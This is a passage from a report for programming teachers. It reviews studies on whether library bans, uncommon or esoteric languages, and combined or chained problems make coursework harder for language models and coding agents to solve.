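Much of the decline follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all k rules with probability p^k. For Claude 4 Opus, with p = 0.888 and five rules, this gives about 0.55, not far above the 0.47 that the researchers measured. A teacher could exploit this by setting many small rules instead of one large one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, a 2026 paper, also reports that performance drops as the number of constraints grows.

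There are several reasons not to apply these percentages directly to coursework. Zhong and colleagues chose the rules to be difficult, and dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without writing worse code. Most of the 30 rules concern style, logic or documentation, such as maximum line length, and only two concern libraries. The models also never saw the checker's results. When the researchers added rules one at a time, they asked the model to revise its code after each new rule but did not tell it which earlier rules the code had broken. A student with access to the checker could give the model that information.

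The extra rules had little effect on whether the programs worked. With five rules in the prompt, GPT-5's success rate on the functional tests fell by a relative 1.9% on the everyday tasks and 6.8% on contest problems. The models could mostly still solve the problems but overlooked some of the rules, a mistake they can correct when a checker's error message points it out.

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) tested rules closer to those used in classrooms. It gave 14 models 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven requirements each. One example requirement is a ban on built-in sorting functions. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, met every requirement in 84% of the tasks, and in 72% its program was also correct. For GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, the figures were 65.6% and 47.9%. Both models usually missed only a few requirements, since on average o3-mini met 96.7% of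 them and GPT-4o met 92.4%. Another language model judged both compliance and correctness by reading the code, so these figures are less reliable than results from running tests on it.

*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores in eight programming languages. On the English prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct code 38.5% of the time and followed the instructions 22.6% of the time. However, the problem writers had removed problems that half of a group of leading models could already solve. Such a benchmark is good for comparing models, but it cannot show how often a model would fail an ordinary exercise with one added rule.

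The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and students now have stronger ones. None of the benchmarks measures the case that matters most to a teacher, which is an easy problem with one or two banned library functions and a checker that reports what is wrong. The results suggest that a model's first answer would sometimes break such a ban, and that pasting the error message back into the model would usually fix it.

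### Textbook substitutes

The main weakness of library bans is that the handwritten substitutes are also standard code. A programmer who cannot use a dictionary searches through a list, and one who cannot use `sorted` usually writes a selection sort or an insertion sort, which introductory textbooks explain line by line. Even a ban on recursion has a well-known workaround, a loop that keeps the unfinished work on a stack. Most bans therefore lead a model to use the second most common solution instead of the most common one. Models can write these routines easily because generations of students have had to write them by hand, so the code has been repeated many times.

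The bans in NeoCoder had more effect partly because they left few standard methods available. As the bans accumulated, GPT-4 used less common and more sophisticated techniques, and more of its programs failed. To get a similar effect, a teacher would have to remove so much of the language that no textbook method remained, as Anthropic did in hiring puzzles with a tiny instruction set. Beginners would also find such an exercise very hard.

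### What a ban costs students

Bans also make students practise a method that working programmers avoid. In a 10,000-word text with 2,000 distinct words, the handwritten program may need up to 20 million comparisons to count them, while a dictionary needs one lookup per word. The handwritten version is also longer and easier to get wrong. Professional rules often require what a classroom ban forbids. For example, Gunnu and colleagues give "use the collections module to count character frequencies" as a typical developer requirement, but the word-counting exercise forbids this.

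The usual reply is that this is the purpose of a first course. Students who have written the search themselves can understand why a dictionary is faster, and they practise loops and lists on a problem whose answer they can check. This is convincing when the course introduces the library version afterwards, but less so in a later course, where students already know how sorting works and the ban only slows their work.

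The rule against `instanceof` avoids the conflict because it bans something the course wants students to avoid in professional work too, so such a rule is worth having even if every model can follow it. Cipriano and Alves recommend that teachers of object-oriented programming give more weight to code quality in general and use an automatic tool for part of the checking.

None of these studies tried a library ban on a real class. To measure the effect, a teacher would have to give comparable groups the same problem with and without the ban, count how many students submitted a model's answer, and later test all the students under supervision. Until someone does this, the claims that bans discourage pasting and help students learn more are plausible but untested.

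Some teaching staff have stopped relying on restrictions alone. Jackson State University's *Assignment Redesign Example* starts from the "four fours" puzzle, in which students write expressions for the numbers 0 to 4 using exactly four fours and a few arithmetic operators. One solution for 3 is `(4 + 4 + 4) // 4`. These limits are much tighter than a ban on sorting, yet the guide classes the exercise as vulnerable because the puzzle is decades old and a model or search engine can supply the answers instantly.

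The redesign leaves the puzzle and its limits unchanged but cuts its value from 40 points to 20. Students earn another 15 points for comments that describe their first idea, the order of operations and an alternative solution, and 5 for predicting the output before they run the program. They must also be ready to explain one of their expressions aloud in the lab. Jackson State University reports no results from the new version. Its guide argues that AI "can't predict what the student expects", but a model can easily invent a plausible prediction and a failed first idea. Only the lab explanation requires students to show what they know without a model's help.

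## Does a less common programming language help?

When an assignment bans library functions, a model can still draw on all the other Python code it has learned from. A teacher can instead choose a language with much less public code, so that the model has had fewer examples to learn from. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra counted GitHub repositories tagged with the names of programming languages in May 2026 and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. They also argue that AI companies have no commercial reason to give models extra training in languages that nobody uses at work.

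Roughly in order of distance from Python, a teacher's choices are:

- a less used teaching language, such as OCaml, which has familiar parts like variables and functions but favours a different style of programming;
- a proof or modelling language, in which students state what must be true of a program or a solution;
- a small language that the instructor invents for the course, which has no public code until a student posts some;
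- an esoteric language, such as Brainfuck, whose inventor made it strange on purpose.

Requiring a specialised Python library, such as Qiskit for quantum computing, is a milder version of the same idea. Switching to another mainstream language is unlikely to help. Sharma and Chopra note that leading models remain accurate in Rust and other languages with less public code than Python.

### Homework in OCaml

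A second-year course at McGill University teaches functional programming, a style that builds programs mainly from functions and mostly avoids changing stored values. About 320 students took it in the autumn of 2022. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si gave nine models that term's ten homework assignments, which contain 53 tasks. Each prompt contained an entire assignment and asked only for code.

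The OCaml compiler and an autograder checked the answers first. Two teaching assistants then looked for faults that tests can miss, such as using a forbidden library function or a very inefficient method. An answer counted as "mastery" only if it passed every test and followed the instructions.

| | Mastery | Could not be graded, mostly because the code did not compile |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 8.7% |
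| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 67.9% |

The best three models earned a B or B+ under the university's grading scale, so a student who only pasted the models' answers would have passed comfortably. The models scored lower than the 90%-plus that leading models reach on well-known Python tests. Zhang, Pientka and Si warn against attributing this gap to OCaml, because the Python tests require one short function at a time and don't grade style.

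Some of the lost marks had little to do with the language. GPT-4o used a type of function that one assignment explicitly banned, the same sort of mistake models make when Python assignments ban libraries. The last two assignments required parts of a type checker and an interpreter, which are hard to write in any language.

Code that does not compile is better evidence of unfamiliarity with OCaml, and it accounted for roughly a third to two-fifths of the top three models' failures. But compiler errors are the easiest for a student to paste back into the model. In a separate test, the researchers gave models short programs written by students, along with the compiler's message. o3-mini repaired 82.4% of the syntax errors and 80.2% of the type errors without making unnecessary changes. A model may do less well on its own longer programs, but the result suggests that a second or third request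 would have recovered many of the lost marks. The models date from early 2025 or before and could not run code, so OCaml homework probably resists current models less than these figures suggest.

### Proofs in Dafny and models in OPL

In Dafny, unlike in OCaml, the programmer also writes a contract, which is a formal statement of what the code requires and guarantees. A tool called a verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* reports one of the few experiments in which researchers tried to make exercises in such a language resist a model and then tested them with students.

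The researchers began by trying existing exercises and found that ChatGPT solved many complex ones at once. They therefore wrote two new problems, about a queue and a search tree, and revised them over five pilot rounds. To leave fewer possible solutions, they fixed some of the contracts and the conditions that the data always had to satisfy. Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto then had 30 minutes for each problem, one with GPT-4.1 and one without. The average marks, out of 20, were:

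| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for a given contract | 19.52 | 9.90 |
| Write both the contract and the code | 15.26 | 8.82 |
| Overall | 17.39 | 9.36 |

All fourteen students passed with the model, but only five passed without it. One student pasted the whole file for the tree problem with the words "solve this" and got correct answers to both parts in a single reply. The researchers concluded that resistant problems are hard to design even with published advice.

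The model helped somewhat less with contracts than with code. On the second part of each problem, students with the model scored 2.92 points lower for the contract than for the code, and only two of the fourteen got a fully verified solution from the model without substantial work of their own. The researchers attribute this to the lack of contracts in most public code, which fits the idea that scarce data makes a task harder for models. Even so, the average of 15.26 is well above a pass.

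Dafny's verifier makes the language demanding, but it also helps students who rely on a model, because it reports which part of the proof failed. Twelve students pasted error messages into the chat, and 43 of the 103 requests contained one. A coding agent could run the verifier itself, so students wouldn't need to paste the messages.

*Modern Constraint Programming Education* (Santanam and Van Hentenryck, 2023) reports how ChatGPT did on the assignments of a Georgia Institute of Technology course that uses a modelling language called OPL. In constraint programming, the student describes the conditions a solution must satisfy, such as that no two deliveries overlap, and a solver searches for one. ChatGPT got the early assignments essentially right. Its answers to the middle assignments were close but usually had syntax or type errors, and it struggled with the final third, on scheduling and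 routing. The report gives no scores and describes a chatbot from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But the pattern is similar to McGill's, in that difficulty depended on the problem as well as the language.

### Esoteric languages without tools

Sharma and Chopra tested the most extreme choice, esoteric languages. They wrote 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked models to solve each one in five languages. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. A Befunge-98 program is a grid in which execution can turn left, right, up or down. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, and Shakespeare programs perform calculations through dialogue between characters in a play.

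The researchers supplied documentation for each language and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed all six tests. They prompted five models in five ways. In the simplest, the model answered once. Another added three solved examples. The remaining three let the model revise its program over at most five rounds, with or without a second request for a critique of the code or a plan for the solution. After each failed attempt, the model was given the test inputs, the expected outputs and its program's output.

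The two strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python. The best result in any esoteric language was nine problems (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 with feedback. No model solved anything in Whitespace, and every problem solved in an esoteric language came from the easiest level. Adding examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. Repeated attempts also made little difference. GPT-5.4 solved 5.0% of the Befunge-98 problems with a single answer per problem, and 8.8% at least once in eight answers.

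Most of the programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 ran but did the wrong thing, while almost none of those in Whitespace and Unlambda were valid. The Whitespace answers contained visible characters even when the researchers told models to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

Sharma and Chopra attribute most of the gap to scarce training data, but they accept that proving this would take a controlled experiment with an invented language. Their own counts are a reason to doubt this explanation, since Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125) yet produced the best scores, while Whitespace produced the worst. How awkward a language is to write probably matters as well, and this affects students too.

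### The same problems with a coding agent

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems. It left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. The first row of this table shows GPT-5.4 in the earlier experiment, with up to five rounds of feedback, and the other rows show the agents.

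| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh, no tools | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
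| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

"Xhigh" is the setting at which GPT-5.4 reasons longest. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 at this setting went from solving 16 of 320 problems to solving 319, and the resistance measure R fell from 0.95 to 0.003. The researchers ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the number of solved problems varied by at most two.

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a method called metaprogramming. An invented example shows how it works. In Brainfuck, memory is a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The signs `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Code in square brackets repeats until the current cell is zero.

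Suppose the task is to read two digits typed together, such as 34, and print their sum, which is always below 10. This Python program generates a Brainfuck solution:

```
code, here = "", 0

def do(cell, symbols):
    global code, here
    code += ">" * (cell - here) + "<" * (here - cell)
    code += symbols
    here = cell

def add(a, b):          # add cell a to cell b, emptying a
    do(a, "[-")
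    do(b, "+")
    do(a, "]")

FIRST, SECOND = 0, 1
do(FIRST, ",")
do(SECOND, ",")
add(FIRST, SECOND)
do(SECOND, "-" * 48 + ".")
print(code)
```

The Brainfuck program `,>,<[->+<]>`, followed by 48 minus signs and a full stop, can add 3 and 4. It reads the two characters, which computers store as the numbers 51 and 52, into two cells. Its loop subtracts one from the first cell and adds one to the second until the first reaches zero, so the second holds 103. The minus signs then subtract 48, leaving 55, the code for the character 7, which the full stop prints.

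The programmer never has to work out where the pointer is, because `do` tracks it and inserts the right number of arrows. Errors in longer handwritten Brainfuck programs tend to come from this bookkeeping. The function `add` also works for any two cells, so later programs can reuse it.

Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth problem, which was to add two integers. The 1,884-character program it wrote directly in Brainfuck failed. It then wrote a Python library to generate Brainfuck code that stored each decimal digit in its own cell, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed all six tests. Opus kept using the library for later problems. GPT-5.4 built a generator with much the same design, although the instructions to the agents had not suggested one.

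### What made the difference

It would be easy to put the whole improvement down to metaprogramming, but the two experiments differed in several other ways.

| | First experiment | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The researchers ran each answer | The agent ran code as often as it liked, on inputs it chose |
| Chances to pass | A first answer and up to five revisions | Three submissions |
| Feedback from the official tests | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | Results only, without inputs or outputs |
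| Earlier work | Each problem started afresh | Files stayed in place for all 80 problems |

The agents saw less of the official tests and had fewer chances to pass them, so leaked answers cannot explain their scores. Their advantages were unlimited trial runs, a place to keep their work and the freedom to write programs in other languages.

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of generators by forbidding them. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 had solved 5 problems without tools, so running its own code and keeping its files raised its total to about 29, and generators raised it to 79. This split is approximate because the researchers enforced the ban by also removing the agents' command line, which an agent could have used for other purposes. The split also applies only to Brainfuck, since the strong agents did well in Shakespeare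 without generators.

The agents needed a language they already knew well, but it did not have to be Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 of the Brainfuck problems with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with generators written in Rust. A teacher cannot stop a student at home from using such a language.

Weaker agents either did not find the method or could not make it work. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of repairing Python projects, the six agents scored within 6.6 points of each other, but here their averages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. An esoteric language may therefore stop a student with a cheap model but not one with an expensive model, which makes it a poor basis for fair marking.

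Some weaker agents can get past even that barrier with help. Written advice to build a generator barely helped the weaker agents, but a small library of ready-made Python functions, with no solved problems, raised Sonnet 4.6's Brainfuck score from 12 to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5's score rose only from 4 to 7. One student with a strong agent could make such a library and share it with the class. If all the homework used the same uncommon language, students could also reuse the library each week.

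The first experiment better represents students who only copy and paste, and the esoteric languages worked very well against them. But a student could ask a chatbot for a Python program that generates the answer, run it and submit the output. Neither experiment tested this. A teacher might respond by limiting program length, since 24,500 characters is a lot of code for adding two numbers, but that is also untested.

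### A language invented for the course

An instructor who invents a language can be sure that no model has seen it. No study has measured how well this works on a real assignment, and Sharma and colleagues leave testing a new language to future work. The closest results come from an experiment by Michael Wang and colleagues (2025), which *EsoLang-Bench* cites. They tested models on four obscure languages, and on one, Pyth, a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples made almost no difference on the five languages that Sharma and colleagues tested, and they think the examples helped with Pyth because it is close to Python.

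If the new language resembles Python, students can learn it quickly, but a model can also apply its training on Python. Only renaming Python's keywords hardly creates an obstacle, since a short script can change them back. If the language is unlike any existing one, prior knowledge no longer gives the model or the students a head start.

The instructor also has to give students a manual and an interpreter, and students can pass both on to an agent. The agents in the second experiment had little more than that. For each language, they received an interpreter and a reference card of about a page with the commands, a few patterns and some common mistakes. The esoteric languages may have been in their training data, so a new language could be somewhat harder. But to generate code from Python, an agent only needs to know the new language's rules and be able to test the results.

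### What students lose

The scarcity that is supposed to hinder models also leaves students with fewer tutorials, worked examples and answers to common questions. Most students in Georgia Tech's course were undergraduates who had taken only two semesters of Python, and Santanam and Van Hentenryck report that most could not learn OPL from its documentation alone. They kept asking for examples and help with debugging. The course offered about 30 hours of video, live help sessions two or three times a week and a forum where staff replied in 47 minutes on average. Few courses could provide this much support for a language chosen only to deter cheating.

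An unfamiliar language can also make cheating more tempting, because students gain more from pasting answers when the language is harder for them than for the model. The students in the Dafny experiment had just finished the part of their course that taught the language, but they still averaged less than half marks on their own. One student wrote no code without the model, explaining that the grammar was unfamiliar, then scored 19 out of 20 with the model's help.

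It is unclear how well students would do in the esoteric languages. One of the two researchers behind *EsoLang-Bench* solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, but the researchers tested no students or other programmers. A beginner who spends a week tracking a Brainfuck pointer learns something about how memory works, but gets little practice at choosing good names, organising a program or reading other people's code.

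### When the subject calls for the language

These drawbacks are easier to accept when the language is part of what the course teaches. OCaml suits the McGill course, where students use it to learn about types, recursion and how interpreters work. A course on proving programs correct needs something like Dafny, and at Georgia Tech fluency in OPL was one of the stated aims. Each of these choices would make sense even if language models did not exist, so any resistance to pasted answers is a bonus, which the teacher should expect to shrink.

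In such courses, the Dafny results support exercises in which students write the contract themselves instead of coding to one the teacher provides. Writing the contract was harder for the model, and deciding exactly what a program should guarantee is also a central skill in the field.

Even Brainfuck is useful in a course on compilers, the programs that translate one language into another. It has so few commands that students can write a complete compiler for it, much like the generators that the agents built. But they would normally write the compiler in a mainstream language, where models are strongest.

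## Are combined problems harder for a model than the same problems set singly?

Library bans and rare languages are meant to make each problem harder. A teacher can also set several unchanged problems as one task, which a submission passes only if every part works. Such a task is easy to build from a course's existing exercises. A model may fail it only because there is more to get right, or because combining the problems creates a difficulty that none of them has alone.

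### What probability alone predicts

If a model solves each part of a combined problem independently with probability p, it solves all N parts with probability p^N, the same formula that applies to following several rules at once. A model that solves 82% of single problems should therefore solve about 67% of pairs and 55% of triples, even if combining the problems adds no difficulty of its own.

This effect is weak when the single problems are easy for the model. Sharifloo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 2 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection that OpenAI's researchers wrote to test Codex. At that rate, the model would solve ten joined problems without a mistake 88% of the time, and a teacher would have to join 57 problems to bring that chance below 50%. The formula also applies to students. A student who gets each part right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance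 of getting all five parts of an assignment right, compared with 94% for the model.

The chance of success falls to p^N only if the marking scheme requires every part to pass. If each part earns its own marks, a model's average mark stays at p however many parts there are.

A model's actual success rate can be higher or lower than p^N. It is higher when the model's successes tend to occur together, for instance because all the parts are of a kind it usually solves. It is lower when the parts interfere with each other, which is what a teacher would hope for.

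### Building one function on another

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of joined problems in *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*. They paired each problem in HumanEval, and in a similar collection of basic Python exercises called MBPP, with a related but harder one. The model had to solve the first problem and then use its own function to solve the second. In an invented example, the first task might be to find the longest word in a sentence, and the second to sort a list of sentences by their longest words.

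A language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, drafted the harder problems along with solutions and test inputs. The researchers ran the solutions and repaired the faulty ones by hand. This was necessary, because only 64% of the drafted solutions for HumanEval Pro worked in the first round. They then tested more than 20 models, including these three:

| | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro, with one worked example in the prompt |
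|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 96.2% | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 72.6% | 79.9% |

The drop of 15 to 20 points includes the effects of other changes besides combining the problems. The second problem was designed to be harder. It was also new, while the HumanEval problems had been public for more than three years and were probably in the training data. A model might have failed many of the harder problems even if given a correct first function.

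A second request would also have fixed some of the failures. Wrong results were the most common fault, and undefined names were among the next most common. Python reports an undefined name as soon as the program runs, and a student can paste the error message back to the model. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and scores for current ones do not seem to have been published.

### Joining problems by a walk on a graph

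*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, compares the same problems alone and together. It starts from existing problems that each have a reference solution and an automatic check. A program then builds the combined tasks without using a language model. It arranges the problems in a graph, linking two problems if they can go into the same task. To make a task at composition level N, it picks one problem at random, then keeps adding a random problem linked to any already picked until it has N.

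The program keeps a task only if it passes two checks:

- Every one of the N problems is still unsolved in the combined program. Otherwise a supposed triple might contain only two real problems.
- The combined reference solution passes the same tests that will later grade the models, so that a task nobody could solve does not count against them.

These checks reject most candidates. Only 25% of the bug pairs and 11% of the triples passed. A teacher who combines old exercises could run the same two checks with the course's tests and reference solutions.

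Fang and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of task:

- In bug repair, the bugs come from real open-source projects, and each one's fix changes a file that another's fix also changes. The program goes back to a version of the project that still contains all of them.
- In proof completion, functions in the language Rust form a chain, with the output of one as the input of the next. The model must add contracts and notes about each loop until a verifier called Verus, which does a similar job to Dafny's, can prove that the whole chain is correct.
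- In complexity analysis, the model reads a chain of Python functions and names how fast the running time grows with the input.
- In clone equivalence, the model reads two chains of Java functions and decides whether they always give the same result.

The first two are closer to programming coursework, because the model has to write something and can correct it after an error. These are the results, with the value of p^N in brackets:

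| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug repair** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% (19%) | 6.5% (8%) | not tested |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% (67%) | 43.5% (55%) | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 86.5% (100%) | 78.6% (100%) | not tested |
| **Proof completion** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% (77%) | 57.9% (68%) | 0% (28%) |
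| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% (88%) | 35.0% (83%) | 0% (54%) |

The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, fails joined bugs about as often as its results on single bugs predict. The two stronger models do worse than predicted, GPT-5.6-Sol by the most. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired all 200 single bugs. Even if its true repair rate were 98.5%, about the lowest plausible given that record, it should have repaired 96% of the triples, so luck on the single bugs cannot explain its shortfall.

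Combined functions are harder to prove correct because each function's contract must be strong enough for the next function, a requirement that doesn't exist when the functions stand alone. In one pair, the first function takes the last character of each string in a list, and the second checks whether any of those characters is a Z. A contract for the first function that specified only the length of its output list would be true and easy to prove, but useless for the chain, because the proof also depends on which characters are in the list. Of GPT-5.6-Sol's failed verifications at N = 3, 70% had errors both in the code that connects the functions and elsewhere in the program.

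The zeros at N = 10 need more caution because the models worked inside a fixed procedure, with at most ten rounds of repair, each limited to 4,096 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). That may be too little for a program of ten functions with all their proofs, and an agent with more freedom might do better. In 19 of the 100 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol did produce a program that Verus accepted, but it had left out required parts of the specification and so had proved less than was required.

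Scores on the other two kinds of task fell more slowly. Between N = 1 and N = 10, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 68.8% to 35.0% on running times and from 98.8% to 72.3% on equivalence. The formula p^N is a poor guide here because the model gives one short answer for the whole chain and can guess it. Nearly all the errors on equivalence were equivalent pairs that the model judged to be different. With ten functions in each chain, it recognised 98.8% of the pairs that differed but only 45.8% of those that were equivalent.

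*Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows that the effect of combining problems depends on the task. It tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, on chains of up to three functions. When the model had to fill in a missing block of code, its score fell from 69% with one function to 16% with three, below the 34% given by p^N. When it had to predict a program's output, its score fell from 94% to 79%, close to the expected 83%. When it translated Java into C, its score fell only from 94% to 90%, which is better than p^N. Combining problems therefore does not guarantee extra difficulty, even for an older model.

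### What counts as interference

Fang and colleagues measured how many failures came from combining bugs by comparing each failed repair task with the model's results on the same bugs set singly. They call a failure an interference error if the model repaired every bug singly but failed the combined task. Among the failures for which they had all the single results, interference errors accounted for every one of GPT-5.6-Sol's, 39% of Kimi-K3's and only 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

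GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired each bug when that bug was set alone, so any failure on a joined task had to count as an interference error. Its result therefore restates the gap between 100% and 78.6% without explaining it. Some of Kimi-K3's 39% may be due to chance, since a model that repairs a bug once can fail on the same bug the next time.

The name suggests that one repair disturbs another, and this can certainly happen. An invented exercise shows how. A file should contain one whole number per line. Part A says to ignore blank lines, and part B says to report the line number of every line that is not a whole number. A student or model might write:

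```
def bad_lines(path):
    lines = open(path).read().split("\n")
    lines = [s for s in lines if s.strip()]          # part A
    return [i for i, s in enumerate(lines, 1)
            if not s.strip().isdigit()]              # part B
```

Each part is a normal solution to its own problem. But if the file contains `12`, then a blank line, then `abc`, the function reports an error on line 2 instead of line 3, because part A removed the blank line before part B counted the lines. The program has to number the lines before discarding the blank ones. Current models would probably avoid this mistake, but larger programs create many opportunities for similar ones. In one of the benchmark's pairs, from a Python library that prints tables, both bugs are in the same function. One puts the column headers in the wrong place, and the other prints headers for an empty table.

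Two features of the experiment could have produced interference errors even where the repairs did not clash. First, the agent had no description of the bugs. It was given the failing tests and told that there might be more than one bug, but it had to work out from the tests how many there were and what each one was. A student's assignment normally describes every part, so a student who pastes it gives the model those descriptions. Second, each run ended after 100 steps, 25 minutes or $1.50 in cost, and these limits were the same for three bugs as for one.

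The agent also had some advantages that a student may lack. It could run the failing tests any number of times, while many teachers hide their tests. Fang and colleagues also graded each repair only on the tests that had been failing, so a repair that broke something else in the project still passed.

### Ten questions in one prompt

Another experiment removes nearly all of these complications. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put unrelated questions into one prompt and checked each answer separately. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked each one alone. They then measured how often the model still got each question right when the prompt held 3, 6, 10 or 20 questions of the same kind.

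These questions came from mathematics, science and general knowledge, and none required writing a program. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points when ten questions shared a prompt. The seven smaller, openly available models in the study also lost accuracy, some far more. Such a loss matters more when every answer has to be right, because a model that drops from 100% to 93% accuracy on each of ten independent questions would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

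The loss depends on selecting questions that the model reliably solves. Joining six questions at random from the full science set lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 89.5% to 88.7%. Joining fewer questions explains some of the difference between the two results, but the full set also includes questions that the model often got wrong on their own.

Li and colleagues traced the loss to shorter reasoning on each question. Models that reason before answering write out their working, so its length can be measured. When k questions shared a prompt, the working for each one shrank to roughly k^m times its length when the question was set alone. The median value of m across the seven open models and six collections of questions was −0.54. With ten questions, each therefore got about 29% of its usual reasoning (10^−0.54 ≈ 0.29). The prompts did not ask for brevity, and nearly all the answers ended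 well below the maximum length.

This figure doesn't apply to every model. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the seven, had a median m of only −0.15, which leaves about 71% of the reasoning at ten questions. Li and colleagues did not fit the formula to Claude Opus 5, but its average output per question fell by 18% when six questions shared a prompt.

Within a joined prompt, the models shortened their reasoning by about the same proportion on every question, whether it needed a little working or a lot. Questions that needed little could still be answered with less, so most of the new errors were on those that needed a lot. On two collections of questions that need little reasoning, joining lowered scores by almost nothing and often raised them. As a check, the researchers gave some open models one question at a time and cut off the working at the length it had reached in a joined prompt. Accuracy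 fell on the same kinds of question, and by even more, probably because the cut came without warning.

Most of the open models spent less reasoning on later questions and got more of them wrong, though Qwen3.8 27B showed no such pattern. Putting the hardest part of an assignment last might therefore work against some models, but a student can easily change the order.

It is uncertain how far this applies to programming. A model that answers in one go could well write the fifth function in a long assignment hastily, but an agent that runs its code has a reason to return to that function when a test fails. Li and colleagues suggest that agents hand demanding steps to a second copy of the model with an empty conversation, which amounts to splitting the assignment automatically.

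### Repairs made one after another

Many assignments build on each other, so a student starts part two with their own code from part one. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *ChainSWE*, using 100 chains of bugs from 54 real Python projects. Nearly all the chains had three bugs, and the fixes within each chain overlapped in the same files. An agent received one bug report at a time. In one condition, the researchers replaced its earlier repairs with the correct ones before each new report. In another, it continued from its own code. They did not tell it whether its earlier repairs had passed.

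Seven models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repaired 58.9% of the bugs on average when the earlier code was correct, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own. The results by position show where the difference arises:

| | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct earlier code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own earlier code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
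| Claude Opus 4.7, correct earlier code | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own earlier code | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since both models did better on the third bug than on the first when they had correct code to build on. Jin and colleagues examined one set of runs and found that 48% of the failures on later bugs did not occur when the same model started from correct code. Where they could trace the cause to a shared file, an earlier repair was usually incomplete. In one case, the correct repair changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed because the supporting changes were missing. Keeping the whole conversation from one bug to the next hardly helped, with an average of 36.9%.

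However, the models repaired every bug in a chain 20.0% of the time when given correct earlier code and 17.0% of the time when continuing from their own. The first figure is close to the 20.4% that p^N gives for three bugs, each with a 58.9% chance of repair. Continuing from their own code therefore made the models fail very few chains that they would otherwise have completed. It mostly hurt their performance on chains in which an earlier repair had already failed.

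Which of these results matters for an assignment depends on the marking scheme. If the parts are marked separately, a model can lose marks on several of them through one early mistake. If every part has to pass, the dependence between parts adds little difficulty beyond what multiplying the model's chances on the separate parts would predict. If the autograder reports on part one before the student starts part two, the student can have the model fix a mistake before it affects later parts.

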